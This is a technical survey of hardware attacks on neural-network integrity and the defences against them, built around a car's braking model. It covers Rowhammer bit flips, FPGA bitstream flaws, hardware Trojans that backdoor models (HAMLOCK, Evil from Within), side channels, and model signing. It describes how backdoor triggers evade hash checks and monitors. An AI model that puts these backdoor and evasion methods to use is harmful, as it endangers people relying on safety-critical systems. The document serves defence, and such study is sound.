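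Lin and colleagues used these errors to attack the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use, rather than a model. Nobody has therefore shown GPUThor ruining a model on a card with error correction on. The silent error and 26 of the 94 detected errors were suitable for the page-table attack. After four days of preparation on the A6000, the attack broke the memory protection in less than two minutes and led to full control of the host computer. Someone with that control could rewrite the weights and switch off the checker.

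The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works on all four cards with error correction on, but the experiments show this only for the A6000. The researchers found no flips on the cards they tried with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6. That doesn't make other devices immune, because earlier researchers had produced flips in LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones.

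The attacker must also be able to run a program on the GPU. A cloud provider sells that access, but a braking computer has no reason to run anyone else's programs. A carmaker that put the braking model and downloadable apps on the same chip would give an attacker that access. Putting them on separate chips with separate memory would prevent the attack more reliably than any check on the weights.

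### What Nvidia advises now

Nvidia issued new guidance in August 2026, which OSG (2026), a network of research computing sites, summarises for administrators. Under the guidance, they should enable error correction and the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can reach. They should watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who can share a GPU. Neither error correction alone nor a driver update is a complete defence.

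Many computers leave the IOMMU off. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that two other teams had already used bit flips in GPU memory to take over the host on such machines. Turning the IOMMU on stops GPUThor's double-flip takeover as demonstrated, but not the version that uses a silent error. Nvidia says in its guidance that proper isolation blocks or substantially limits the attack, so administrators can count on it only to limit the attack.

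A burst of repaired flips in the error counts can reveal an attack long before a triple flip occurs. But Lin and colleagues found that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops, so watching it is not a complete defense. They recommend stronger error-correcting codes, better protection inside the memory chips, or integrity checks on the data, all of which would require extra storage or reduce speed.

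### An attack that doesn't need the weights

Abumandour and colleagues developed CoarseHammer, an attack that targets biases and the values that a language model uses to normalise its intermediate results. Systems often store these at high precision, and a flip almost anywhere in them can do serious damage. The attacker can therefore use whichever bit the memory happens to flip, and needs to know only the model's structure, meaning its layers and their sizes. This makes keeping the weights secret or frequently retraining the model much less useful as a defence.

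This makes a vulnerable cell much easier to find. In simulated memory where only one bit in 100 million could be flipped, the chance of being able to flip one specific bit was 0.26%, but the chance of being able to flip at least one useful bit was 95% or more for each of the six convolutional networks. In the same simulated memory, CoarseHammer reduced models to the accuracy of random guessing in up to 84% of runs. Three earlier attacks, which had access to some or all of the weights, never succeeded.

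The researchers also ran the whole attack on a real computer with an Intel processor, up-to-date software and memory that had the usual Rowhammer protection. The median attack reduced the accuracy of four language models to 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, the score expected from guessing. It brought four of the six convolutional networks to about chance and reduced another, ResNet50, from 96% to 21%. In a separate experiment, continued retraining didn't prevent the attack, because retraining changes the values of the biases but not their size or format.

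Two defences also did little to stop the attack. Range restriction keeps intermediate results within their normal range, but the integer models already did nearly the same thing, so the attack succeeded just as often. DeepDyve runs a second model alongside the main one and compares their answers. It flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack but couldn't recover the correct outputs.

A braking model might have 1,000 biases, taking up 4 KB. A carmaker could store two extra copies of them on the chip or hash them before every decision, using almost no extra memory or computation. CoarseHammer doesn't weaken a hash that covers every parameter, because the attacker still has to change the data.

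### Checksums and hashes made for neural networks

The earliest checks of this kind aimed to detect attacks without slowing the model much. RADAR (2021) divides the weights into groups and stores a 2-bit checksum for each group. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) report in *DeepNcode* that RADAR has a detection rate of 96.1% on ResNet-18, an image model with about 11 million weights, and adds less than 1% to the computation. The checksums take up 5.6 KB, with one for roughly every 500 weights.

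An attacker who can flip a bit in a weight may also be able to defeat the check by flipping the matching checksum, which takes just one more fault. RADAR therefore needs protected memory on the chip for its check values. At the same rate, the braking model would need only 500 bytes, which is reasonable for a new chip, but an existing device may not have such memory.

HASHTAG (2021) stores hashes of a model's layers and compares them with hashes computed while the model runs. In the paper's tests, it detected every attack on ResNet-18 with 1.8 KB of storage and 0.01% extra computation. That result covers only the attacks tested, so it is weaker evidence than the mathematical guarantee of a strong hash over all the weights.

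A long hash is also harder to forge with Rowhammer than a short checksum, even if both are in ordinary memory. Changing the weights changes about half the bits of a 256-bit hash, so the attacker would have to flip around 128 specific bits of the stored copy without disturbing the rest. An attacker who knows the design would more likely target a layer that the check doesn't cover, attack just after a check finishes, or flip a bit in the program that compares the hashes.

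### Codes that resist or repair flips

Another approach makes each flip less useful to an attacker. In ordinary 4-bit storage, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so one flip changes 5 into −3. DeepNcode, the method of Velčický and colleagues, replaces each weight with a longer code word, chosen so that harmful changes need more flips. In their example, changing 5 into −3 takes seven flips.

In tests, successful attacks on 8-bit models needed up to 12.4 times as many flips as before. The method requires at least 50% more memory but hardly any extra time. It assumes that the attacker knows the model and can flip any chosen bit in data memory, but cannot tamper with the program that decodes the weights. However, GPUThor produced hundreds to thousands of times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks, so a defence that requires at most 12.4 times as many offers limited reassurance.

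*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) repairs the weights instead. It first damages each layer of a model in turn to measure how much accuracy drops. It then protects only the highest bits of the weights in the most sensitive layers, using an error-correcting code that can repair up to 12 wrong bits in a group. The code's parity bits need no extra memory because they replace the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where small changes have little effect on accuracy.

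A secret key determines how SANAI hides the parity and which weights share a group. The key spreads neighbouring weights among groups across the layer, so an attacker cannot deliberately overload one group by concentrating flips on twelve neighbours. In one test, 500 flips chosen by an attacker reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on a ten-category task to 10.1%, and SANAI restored it to 94.9%. An attacker who knew how the code worked needed 23 times as many errors to do as much damage as on an unprotected model.

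Rahaman and colleagues claim that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal even if 12% of the stored bits are wrong. They state openly that this assumes errors occur only in the protected layers, not in the layers that hold the parity bits. In their strongest setting, each group has 48 protected bits. If 12% of those are wrong, the group has about six errors on average, well below the 12 that can be corrected. If the parity bits had the same error rate, the average would exceed 15 and more than three-quarters of the groups would be beyond repair.

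An attacker who knows this could damage the layers that carry the parity. Without extra memory, SANAI can protect at most 48% of a model, because the parity for more than that doesn't fit in the sturdier layers. The method works on integer weights, so a maker would have to separately protect the biases that CoarseHammer attacks. The reported 0.41% increase in chip area comes from a design for a small array of 64 multipliers with a circuit that detects flips. Repairing 12 errors per group takes more complicated circuitry.

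### Proving that a model tolerates a flip

As an alternative to testing, Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, tries to prove mathematically that no bit flip within set limits can change a model's decision for a given range of inputs. For example, one flip can turn a 4-bit weight of −1 (1111) into 7, −5, −3 or −2. The tool treats the weight as an unknown number between −5 and 7 and calculates the range of scores the model could produce.

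If the braking score stayed above 0.8 across that whole range, no single flip in that weight could stop the car from braking for those pictures. If the range is too wide to be conclusive, the tool converts the question into an exact optimisation problem, which is slower but can either complete the proof or find a flip that changes the decision.

The researchers tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons on handwritten digits and aircraft collision avoidance. They considered one to four flipped bits and by default assumed that only one weight changes. That assumption is realistic for particle strikes, especially if the device regularly reloads its weights so that errors can't build up, but it is too optimistic for GPUThor, which could reach dozens of bits in 1 MB. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of flips. A braking model with eight million bits has eight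 million possible single flips but about 32 trillion pairs.

### Checking every read

An accelerator can also check a keyed tag each time it reads a block of weights from memory, with the key kept inside the chip. Lin and colleagues say that memory integrity protection would prevent their exploits.

Checking the weights at each read leaves almost no time between check and use, but it takes storage and bandwidth. An 8-byte tag for each 64-byte block adds 12.5% to storage, or 125 KB for the braking model. Larger blocks need fewer tags, but the chip has to wait longer for a complete block to check. To save time, the chip can start multiplying immediately and withhold the final decision until every tag has passed.

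An attacker who knows about the tags can still cause false alarms by flipping bits. The attacker could also take over the software that is allowed to load new weights, and the chip would then compute valid tags for the attacker's model. To prevent this, the chip itself should verify the maker's signature before accepting any weights.

The table compares the measures. Its figures come from different models, attacks and hardware, so they don't establish a ranking. The row for checked reads is calculated from the block and tag sizes above, not measured.

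| Measure | Detection or tolerance | Extra storage | Slowdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECDED on an A6000 | Repairs one flip per 16 bytes, detects two, can miss three | About 6.25% | 3–10% | Automatic for one flip; GPU reset for two |
| RADAR | 96.1% detection on ResNet-18 | 5.6 KB | Under 1% | Exact weights need a clean copy |
| HASHTAG | 100% detection on ResNet-18 | 1.8 KB | 0.01% | Needs a clean copy |
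| DeepNcode | 8-bit models need up to 12.4 times as many flips | 50–125% | Negligible | None |
| SANAI | Tolerates 12% wrong bits if parity stays clean | None | None in the hardware design | Repairs the protected bits |
| BFAVerifier | Proves tolerance of 1–4 flips in small networks | None | None during use | Unnecessary within the proven limits |
| Tag on every 64-byte read | A forged block passes 1 time in 2^64 | 12.5% | 12.5% more data to read | Needs a clean copy |

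The specialised methods have little advantage for a model as small as the braking model. Hashing the whole model takes 0.5 ms at the speed assumed earlier and needs 32 bytes of protected storage. Checksums for groups of weights are more useful when a model is too large to hash in time, or when the device must locate the part to reload.

### What to do after an alarm

Detecting a change is useful only if the device then does something safe. The braking system should first discard the decision it was making, so it must hold each decision until the check has finished. If the check takes 0.5 ms, a car at 100 km/h travels 1.4 centimetres in that time. Without this hold, a delay like the A6000's 10 ms may let a corrupted decision reach the brakes before the alarm does.

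If the car uses a rolling check that takes 200 ms to cover all the weights, up to 20 earlier decisions may also be wrong. The controller can't undo earlier braking, but it should reset its count of agreeing decisions. Any record of obstacles it built from those pictures is also suspect.

The quickest repair is to reload the weights. Reading 1 MB from flash memory at 100 MB a second would take 10 ms, and checking the copy would take another 0.5 ms. The car would miss one or two decisions and travel about 0.3 to 0.6 metres. A verified spare copy in separate memory would avoid most of this delay.

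Reloading the weights works well after an accidental flip because the same bit is unlikely to flip again soon. A Rowhammer attack, however, may corrupt the new copy within minutes, because the same memory cells remain vulnerable and the hostile program may still be running. The car should put the new copy in a different part of memory and stop any program that isn't essential. If the check soon fails again, the car should act as if the cause is still present.

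At that point, the car needs a backup that doesn't share the same memory, because the attacker may be able to reach any model stored there. The backup could be a second processor with its own copy of the model, or a simpler system that uses radar to detect large obstacles. A backup that only compares answers, as DeepDyve does, can detect an error but can't necessarily determine what the car should do instead.

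If no backup is available, the system has to stop. For a car with a driver, this means turning off automatic braking and displaying a clear warning. A driverless car would have to slow down and pull over, so it needs some backup even to stop safely. Braking hard at every alarm would be dangerous because an attacker could trigger alarms to cause rear-end collisions.

Stopping also lets an attacker disable the system without changing any of its decisions. On the A6000, one double flip makes the whole GPU unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues estimate that repeated attacks would put a cloud machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day, based on an average repair time of 0.3 hours. A car's computer would restart much faster, but at 100 km/h even a ten-second restart would leave the car without automatic braking for 278 metres.

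A maker should therefore decide in advance how many times the car may reload before it switches to the backup, and log every alarm. One flip in a month is probably an accident. Several flips in an hour, or several in the biases, suggest an attack or failing memory, and the car should not return to normal operation until a workshop has inspected it.

### Which attacks hardwiring prevents

These attacks cannot change hardwired weights, however many bits an attacker can flip, because the weights are built into the circuit rather than stored in memory. This rules out GPUHammer's exponent flips, attacks that search for harmful bits in integer weights, and triple flips that SECDED misses.

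CoarseHammer shows why the designer has to hardwire the small parts of a model too. The designs for language models concentrate on the large weight matrices, which use most of the memory and energy. Leaving the biases and normalisation values in DRAM would simplify the chip but expose the bits that do the most damage when flipped. For the braking model, hardwiring 996 KB of weights and keeping 4 KB of biases in external memory could be almost as unsafe as keeping everything there.

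Attacks on the rest of the computer remain possible. GPUThor's takeover would still work if a vulnerable GPU prepared the pictures for a hardwired braking chip. Abumandour and colleagues list two attacks that flip bits in program code rather than model parameters. Moving the arithmetic into a fixed circuit removes some of that code, but not the code that handles input and output.

A chip can also avoid Rowhammer without a hardwired model. Rowhammer works on DRAM by exploiting the charge that leaks from its cells, and on-chip memory generally uses a different kind of cell that does not leak charge in this way. Rowhammer therefore cannot flip the weights and biases of an ASIC that holds them all on the chip once they are loaded, and the ASIC's maker can still replace a faulty model.

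## Laboratory attacks on FPGAs and ASICs

Keeping the weights on a dedicated chip stops Rowhammer, but other attacks may still work. An FPGA loads its circuit from a file, so anyone who can replace the file can replace the model. An ASIC has no circuit file to replace, so attackers have to corrupt the design before manufacture, disturb the chip while it runs, or attack any weights it still loads. Researchers have tried most of these attacks on FPGAs, which are easy to buy and reconfigure. The evidence about ASICs comes mainly from simulations and from similar circuits tested on FPGAs.

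### Starbleed

An FPGA usually reads its bitstream from a separate memory chip at start-up. Xilinx, now part of AMD, gave its 7-series FPGAs two protections for this file. The product's maker encrypts the bitstream with a key stored inside the FPGA and adds a message authentication code, so that nobody else should be able to read the design or load a different one.

Ender, Moradi and Paar showed in *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2020) that both protections fail. The chips use CBC encryption, which lets an attacker make precise changes to encrypted data without the key. They also carry out the bitstream's commands as they arrive, before checking the authentication code, so altered commands take effect before the chip can reject them. The researchers altered an encrypted bitstream so that the FPGA copied part of the decrypted design into a register that keeps its contents through a reset. When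 the authentication code didn't match, the chip reset itself, and the researchers then read the decrypted data from the register.

Each attempt reveals 32 bits, so a 4 MB bitstream would take about a million attempts, which are easy to automate. *Starbleed* (2020), the researchers' conference slides, also explains why authentication fails. The key for the authentication code is inside the encrypted bitstream, so an attacker who has decrypted the file can compute a valid code for any design. The attacker could then make a braking system on a 7-series chip load different weights, a different threshold or a circuit that never brakes.

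Xilinx couldn't correct the flaw with an update because the faulty sequence is part of the silicon. According to the slides, owners of existing chips can only make the attack harder, while newer FPGA series check the bitstream before using it.

The attack needs only access to the interface a device uses to configure its FPGA. Tech Monitor reports that Xilinx replied that the only proven way to carry it out requires close physical access. The researchers' university, Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2020), warned that an attacker might eventually do it remotely. Both can be right, because if an ordinary processor in the car loads the bitstream, an attacker who takes over that processor may have all the access they need.

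### Newer FPGA families

UltraScale and UltraScale+, the successors to the 7-series, are not vulnerable to Starbleed, but researchers have found other weaknesses in them. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) describes an attack called JustSTART on chips that check a bitstream's RSA signature without also requiring encryption. An attacker could make such a chip load any bitstream without an authentication error. AMD thanks five people for reporting the attack, including all three Starbleed researchers.

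A maker can prevent JustSTART by setting a fuse, a one-time switch inside the chip, that makes the FPGA accept only encrypted bitstreams. AMD adds that if the design doesn't have to be secret, the encryption key needs no special handling. A maker who cared only about integrity could reasonably have relied on a signature alone, which would have left the chip open to this attack.

Mistakes in design software can also undermine the protection. *Design Advisory for UltraScale 3D ICs and UltraScale+ 3D ICs* (AMD, 2024) warns that AMD's design tool sometimes accepted insecure encryption settings for FPGAs built from several pieces of silicon. An attacker with one of the resulting bitstreams could forge others that any chip with the same key would accept. Releasing a corrected bitstream under the old key wouldn't stop this, because the attacker could keep using the faulty one.

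All About Circuits' *Security Flaw Found in Xilinx Zinc UltraScale+ Encrypt Only Secure Boot* reports a separate flaw in the Zynq UltraScale+, a chip that combines an FPGA with ordinary processor cores. The flaw is in a start-up mode that relies on encryption, and it has two parts, one of which nobody can fix. The chip also offers a start-up mode based on a hardware root of trust, so a carmaker can avoid the problem by choosing that mode before the cars leave the factory.

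Other attacks read secrets from the chip with laboratory equipment. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks ("Chypnosis") on FPGAs* (2025) describes an attack that lowers the supply voltage and takes measurements while the chip's contents are not changing. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* describes light-based measurements through the back of a 7-series chip. After the FPGA decrypts a partial bitstream, which changes part of the circuit while the rest keeps running, these measurements could recover it. The attacker needs physical access to the chip and the specialised equipment that manufacturers use to investigate failed chips.

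In some FPGAs made from several pieces of silicon, an attacker can open the package and read the unencrypted design from the connections between the pieces, according to AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices*. AMD says it has a mitigation.

Reading a bitstream doesn't change it, so these physical attacks are mainly a threat to confidentiality. JustSTART and the insecure settings matter more for a braking system because they let an attacker load a different model. The maker can avoid both, but only by choosing the right settings. A carmaker using FPGAs should require encryption as well as signatures, give each car its own key, and try to load a forged bitstream during acceptance tests.

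### Thrangrycat

Compromising an FPGA does more damage when the FPGA verifies the rest of the device. In 2019, researchers at Red Balloon Security disclosed Thrangrycat, a weakness in Cisco network equipment that used an FPGA as its root of trust. An attacker could reconfigure that FPGA by changing its bitstream.

A car that used an FPGA to hash its braking model at start-up could have the same weakness. In that case, moving the check out of software would not have made it harder to rewrite.

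The Cisco case, which *HAMLOCK* cites as evidence that hardware backdoors exist, is better evidence of a design weakness, because the researchers had to change the bitstream themselves. A root of trust needs to be in read-only memory or fixed circuitry, or at least in an FPGA whose bitstream has been verified by a component that can't be modified.

### A Trojan that swaps weights inside the chip

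A hardware Trojan does not have to get past the checks on a bitstream or model file, because the malicious circuit is already in the approved hardware. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put one into a commercial Xilinx accelerator design and ran it on an FPGA board. The Trojan made a traffic-sign classifier running on the accelerator classify stop signs as right-of-way signs whenever the image contained a certain pattern.

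The accelerator copies weights from shared memory into an on-chip buffer, a few at a time. The Trojan sits on that path and replaces the incoming values with its own when the accelerator requests data from certain memory addresses. The original weights in memory don't change.

The group replaced 30 weights. When the pattern covered 6.25% of the picture, the model classified 78.15% of the stop signs as right-of-way signs. Accuracy on normal pictures was around 94%, the same as for the clean model after rounding to 8 bits. The Trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and added no clock cycles, so timing the chip wouldn't reveal it. The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that is their share of the last layer, which has about 44,000 parameters. Their share of the whole network is much smaller.

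Rounding was the main obstacle. Before rounding, changing seven weights was enough for a 90% success rate. After rounding, the success rate levelled off at 83%, even when the Trojan replaced 100 weights, the most the group tried.

The attacker needs access twice. First, a chip designer, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks or a factory has to insert the Trojan, usually before the model has been trained. Later, someone has to extract the model from a finished device, work out which weights to replace and load the new values into the Trojan. For a car, Warnecke and colleagues suggest that this second step could happen in a workshop, through a break-in or by remote access. They consider the attack realistic for governments and multinational corporations. The second step doesn't require the training data, and the group prepared its backdoor with 30 photographs of local stop signs.

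Hardwiring would remove the path this Trojan uses, because the chip would no longer load weights. But the factory would receive the complete model along with the circuit, so a malicious factory could work out the backdoor in advance and build it in, without needing access to the car later.

### HAMLOCK's two halves

HAMLOCK, the attack that divides a backdoor between the weights and the chip, uses an even smaller circuit. The attacker alters up to three neurons so that they respond strongly to a trigger, such as a coloured square of 3 × 3 pixels. In the simplest version, a neuron's output is positive when the trigger is present and negative otherwise. The Trojan reads only the sign bit. If the output is positive, a second circuit adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen class.

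If a car with this Trojan in its braking chip approached a lorry with the trigger on its rear doors, the model would correctly compute a high score for "obstacle" and a low one for "road clear". The Trojan would then raise the "road clear" score above the "obstacle" score, and the car wouldn't brake.

The researchers tested the attack on four image sets: handwritten digits, traffic signs, and two collections of everyday objects. The single-neuron version succeeded on every triggered image in all four. A version that spreads the signal over three neurons, which is harder to find by inspecting the model, succeeded on all the triggered digits and 93–97% of the triggered images in the other sets. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. Without the malicious chip, the altered model assigned at most 0.6% of triggered images to the attacker's class.

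*HAMLOCK* reports that the Trojan adds as little as 0.01% to a chip's area and power. The added area never exceeded 0.1%, but in the smallest of three accelerators, the single-neuron version of the Trojan increased power use by 1.14% and the three-neuron version by 3.39%. These figures come from design software for a 45 nm process. The researchers did not manufacture a chip, so nobody has measured whether the extra power would stand out from normal variation between chips.

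The attacker has to know the model's weights and control the chip's design, its manufacture or the tools that convert the model into a circuit. A small set of ordinary images is enough to tune the three-neuron version. In one test, five images gave a 70% success rate and 500 gave 98%.

A Trojan could also use a simple counter to stay inactive for 100 million decisions, which is about 278 hours of driving for the braking system. Few acceptance tests last that long, and when the brakes failed, the cause might look like wear or a random fault.

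### Why the hash still matches

A hash check can miss these attacks for different reasons. The Trojan in *Evil from Within* replaces weights only after they enter the accelerator. The car's processor hashes the approved copy in memory, so the hash matches.

HAMLOCK does alter the weights, but if the attacker alters the model before publishing it, the carmaker's download still matches the published hash. The model also passes software tests, because they run without the malicious circuit.

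The carmaker might instead train a clean model and send it to a chip company that secretly alters it. The weights on the chip would then have the wrong hash, but the carmaker would have to read them back to find out. HAMLOCK describes this as practically impossible, since the weights may be inside the chip or in an encrypted bitstream. Encryption that protects the design from thieves can therefore prevent the customer from inspecting it. The chip could have a circuit that reports the hash of its weights, but the company that added the Trojan would also have built that circuit.

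### Finding a Trojan

Neither paper reports a Trojan found in a neural-network chip in use. HAMLOCK acknowledges a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" but argues that known weaknesses in other hardware make the threat credible. The experiments show that a very small circuit is enough for an attack once the attacker controls the design. They give no estimate of how likely a carmaker's supplier is to do this, and a supplier has much to lose if caught.

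The most direct defence is to photograph the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct its circuit from the images. Warnecke and colleagues point out that this requires expensive equipment and rare skills, and that inspectors must then recognise a malicious function in an unfamiliar design. The task is easier if the carmaker designed the chip and distrusts only the factory, because inspectors can compare the images with the original layout. If the designer added the Trojan, inspectors have no clean layout to compare with the images.

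A Trojan in the photomasks appears on every chip made with them, so carefully inspecting one chip could reveal it. But if the factory altered only 1% of the chips, the carmaker would have to inspect about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one.

Run-time monitoring is the other main proposal. Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's researchers, told Help Net Security, in *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, that inspecting finished chips and monitoring the model's internal behaviour could together be an effective defence. However, nobody tested a detector that watches the model's internal values on the malicious chip. In his own paper's tests of the complete system, with the Trojan active, two detectors that look only at inputs and outputs did little better than guessing. A monitor of internal values would also have to come from a different supplier, or the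 same factory could disable it.

A simpler kind of monitoring is to run the approved model in software on a separate processor and compare its answers with the chip's. The comparison has to continue while the car is driving, because both versions get ordinary test pictures right. A processor that could manage only ten pictures a second would check one decision in ten. At 100 km/h, the car would travel at most 2.8 metres between a trigger coming into view and the start of the next check, and further while the processor finished it. The comparison would catch both of the Trojans described here, as long as the software copy is clean. With HAMLOCK, even the altered model could serve as the copy, since it gives the right answer in software.

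Warnecke and colleagues also suggest shuffling the order in which weights reach the accelerator. Their Trojan locates its target weights by memory address, and shuffling would stop this from working. It wouldn't remove or reveal the Trojan, and it wouldn't help against HAMLOCK in a chip built for one model, because each neuron has a fixed place in the circuit.

### Lasers, voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses

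Lasers, voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses can disturb a calculation without changing the chip's design. Most of the physical attacks Hommes and colleagues reviewed were on microcontrollers, but FPGAs are vulnerable too. Warnecke and colleagues cite an experiment in which glitches caused wrong answers on the Xilinx accelerator they later used for their Trojan. The attackers in that experiment did not choose which wrong answer the accelerator gave.

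Hardwired weights can't change in this way, but the adders that process them can still produce a wrong result. That error disappears when the next picture arrives. On an FPGA, an error may last longer, because the chip stores its configuration in memory cells, and a fault in one of them changes the circuit until the chip reloads its bitstream.

A controller that waits for three agreeing decisions protects better against brief faults that prevent braking than against those that cause it. Suppose an attacker can reverse each braking decision with a probability of one half, independently of the others. To prevent braking for a full second, the attacker must never leave three correct decisions in a row among the hundred made in that time, and the chance of this is about 1 in 3,800. To make the car brake on an empty road, the attacker needs only three successes in a row at any point in that second,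 which is almost certain.

The equipment limits where these attacks can happen. Laser attacks generally need a steady laboratory set-up, so they are unlikely in a moving car. A small device connected to the power supply is more plausible, but someone would have to install it, and anyone with that access could also cut the wire to the brakes. Physical faults are a more serious concern when the person who has the device is not supposed to control it, as with a rented car or a shared delivery robot.

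### Reading weights from power use

A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it is processing. In *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware*, Dubey and Aysu used this to recover weights from a neural network on an FPGA. Every weight in their network was either +1 or −1, and the inputs were 784-pixel images of handwritten digits.

The chip adds the pixels in stages, and after the second stage each register holds a combination of four pixels, each added or subtracted. Four weights with two possible values each give 16 combinations. The attacker knows the picture, so they can calculate what the register would hold for each combination and compare those predictions with the measured power. After about 45,000 measurements, the attacker could identify the correct combination with more than 99.99% confidence. They can then move on to the next four weights.

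The braking system makes a hundred decisions a second, so recording 45,000 of them would take seven and a half minutes. But each of its 8-bit weights has 256 possible values, so a group of four would have about 4.3 billion combinations. An attacker would therefore have to find a point in the circuit where one weight alone affects the power consumption. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, in *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models*, give the number of measurements for Dubey's attack as only 200. Dubey and Aysu's own figure is much higher, and it is safer to use theirs.

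The same review describes an electromagnetic attack on microcontrollers that recovered a network's layers and weights in sequence. The researchers could identify each neuron's activation function from timing alone. The simplest function took about 10 microseconds, while two others took 163 and 208. A dedicated chip that always takes the same number of clock cycles removes these timing differences, but its power use can still depend on the weights.

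Encrypting external memory doesn't hide the pattern of memory accesses. Batina and colleagues report an attack on an accelerator in which this pattern revealed the network's structure, even though all data outside the chip was encrypted. With some further information, the attackers could also recover weights, but they demonstrated this only for the first layer. The attack required observing the memory traffic, for example with a probe on the bus or through control of the operating system. Keeping all the weights on the chip would remove most of that traffic.

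Dubey and Aysu's defence is masking, which splits each sensitive value into random parts. The chip might process 5 as 12 and −7 in one calculation and as −30 and 35 in the next. It works on the parts separately, so the power used to process either one doesn't depend on the 5. The two researchers built masked versions of the main neural-network operations and prepared a chip containing them for manufacture in a 130 nm process. Masking makes the circuit larger and doesn't protect against lasers or glitches, which they left to other defences.

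Extracting weights doesn't alter the braking model, but it can help prepare an attack that does, such as the second step of *Evil from Within*. Hardwiring makes a leak permanent because the maker can't send out new weights. One extracted copy also reveals the weights used in every car with the same chip.

### Which attackers a dedicated chip stops

The table compares three kinds of chip with an ordinary processor that keeps the model in DRAM. "Costlier" means the attacker needs more access, skill or equipment than with the ordinary processor, and "unaffected" means the attack is about as practical. No one has published an attempt to tamper with a hardwired chip, so the entries for those chips are inferred from how they work.

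| Adversary | FPGA | ASIC with rewritable weights | ASIC with hardwired weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the device's software and tries to replace the model | Costlier if the chip correctly authenticates its bitstream and weights; otherwise unaffected | Costlier if the chip itself verifies a signature; otherwise unaffected | Blocked |
| Controls the device's software and alters the picture or the braking command | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
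| Runs an unprivileged program and uses Rowhammer on the weights | Blocked while all weights are on the chip; unaffected if they are in DRAM | Blocked while all weights are on the chip; unaffected if they are in DRAM | Blocked |
| Has the device and wants a lasting change to the model | Costlier with sound bitstream protection; Starbleed defeats it on the 7-series | Costlier if the chip verifies a signature | Costlier: must replace the chip |
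| Has the device and causes brief faults | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Has the device and measures power to copy the weights | Costlier with masking; otherwise unaffected | Costlier with masking; otherwise unaffected | Costlier with masking; otherwise probably unaffected |
| Controls the design tools | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Controls the chip factory | Costlier: the factory doesn't know the later design | Costlier if the model comes later: needs access to the finished device | Unaffected: the factory receives the whole model |

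## Signatures, attestation and ledger records in working systems

A chip that accepts new weights has to distinguish the maker's weights from an attacker's, usually by verifying a digital signature. Nvidia now signs the models it publishes, and iPhones send data to Apple's AI servers only after verifying what software those servers loaded. Neither system is meant for cars, but together they include most of the steps a carmaker would need to protect the braking model on its way from the developer to the car.

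| Step | What success proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hashes and signs the model | Someone with the private key approved these exact files | The files were clean, and nobody stole the key |
| A public log records the signature | The signature existed by a certain time, and the record hasn't changed | Everyone sees the same log, and somebody reads it |
| The car verifies the signature at start-up | The files match the signed ones | The checking code is genuine, and nothing alters the weights later |
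| A protected component records what the car loads | The record includes every item reported to it, in order | The first program is genuine and reports the next one correctly |
| An outsider requests an attestation | A component with a trusted key sent this record in reply | The key is still secret, and the outsider knows the correct values |

### Signing the files together

A model usually consists of several files. If the carmaker signed the weights and the settings separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old settings file, and both signatures would still verify. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a format that avoids this. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). It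 puts the signature in a separate file, so the model files don't change.

The braking model's manifest should include the weights, the code that prepares the pictures and the settings file with the 0.8 threshold.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. Any later change, such as rounding the weights to 8 bits, produces a new model that needs its own signature. The car should verify the signature after downloading the files and again just before loading them.

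A developer can also sign claims about a model, such as what data it learned from or how well it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the claim, but the claim may be false. The coalition answers that customers can stop trusting a developer who signs false claims. That may work for a company choosing a chatbot, but a carmaker might not discover a false claim about pedestrian detection until after an accident, so it would have to repeat the important tests itself.

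The format also leaves the carmaker to deal with replay attacks. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues hoped to add the model's version, among other details, to the format. Until they do, a carmaker can put the version number in the signed settings file.

### Sigstore's public log

An attacker who steals a private signing key can sign harmful models for as long as others trust that key. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by using a new key for each signature:

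1. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email account.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a new key for about ten minutes.
3. The developer's computer signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the model-signing tool. The verification command it gives includes the account that should have signed the model. The log entry shows that the signature dates from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

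An attacker who takes over the developer's account can still sign a harmful model, but the signature will appear in the log, where the developer can spot it. This helps only if someone is watching the log and has time to react. A carmaker could have its cars wait a day after an update appears in the log before installing it, but this would also delay urgent repairs by a day.

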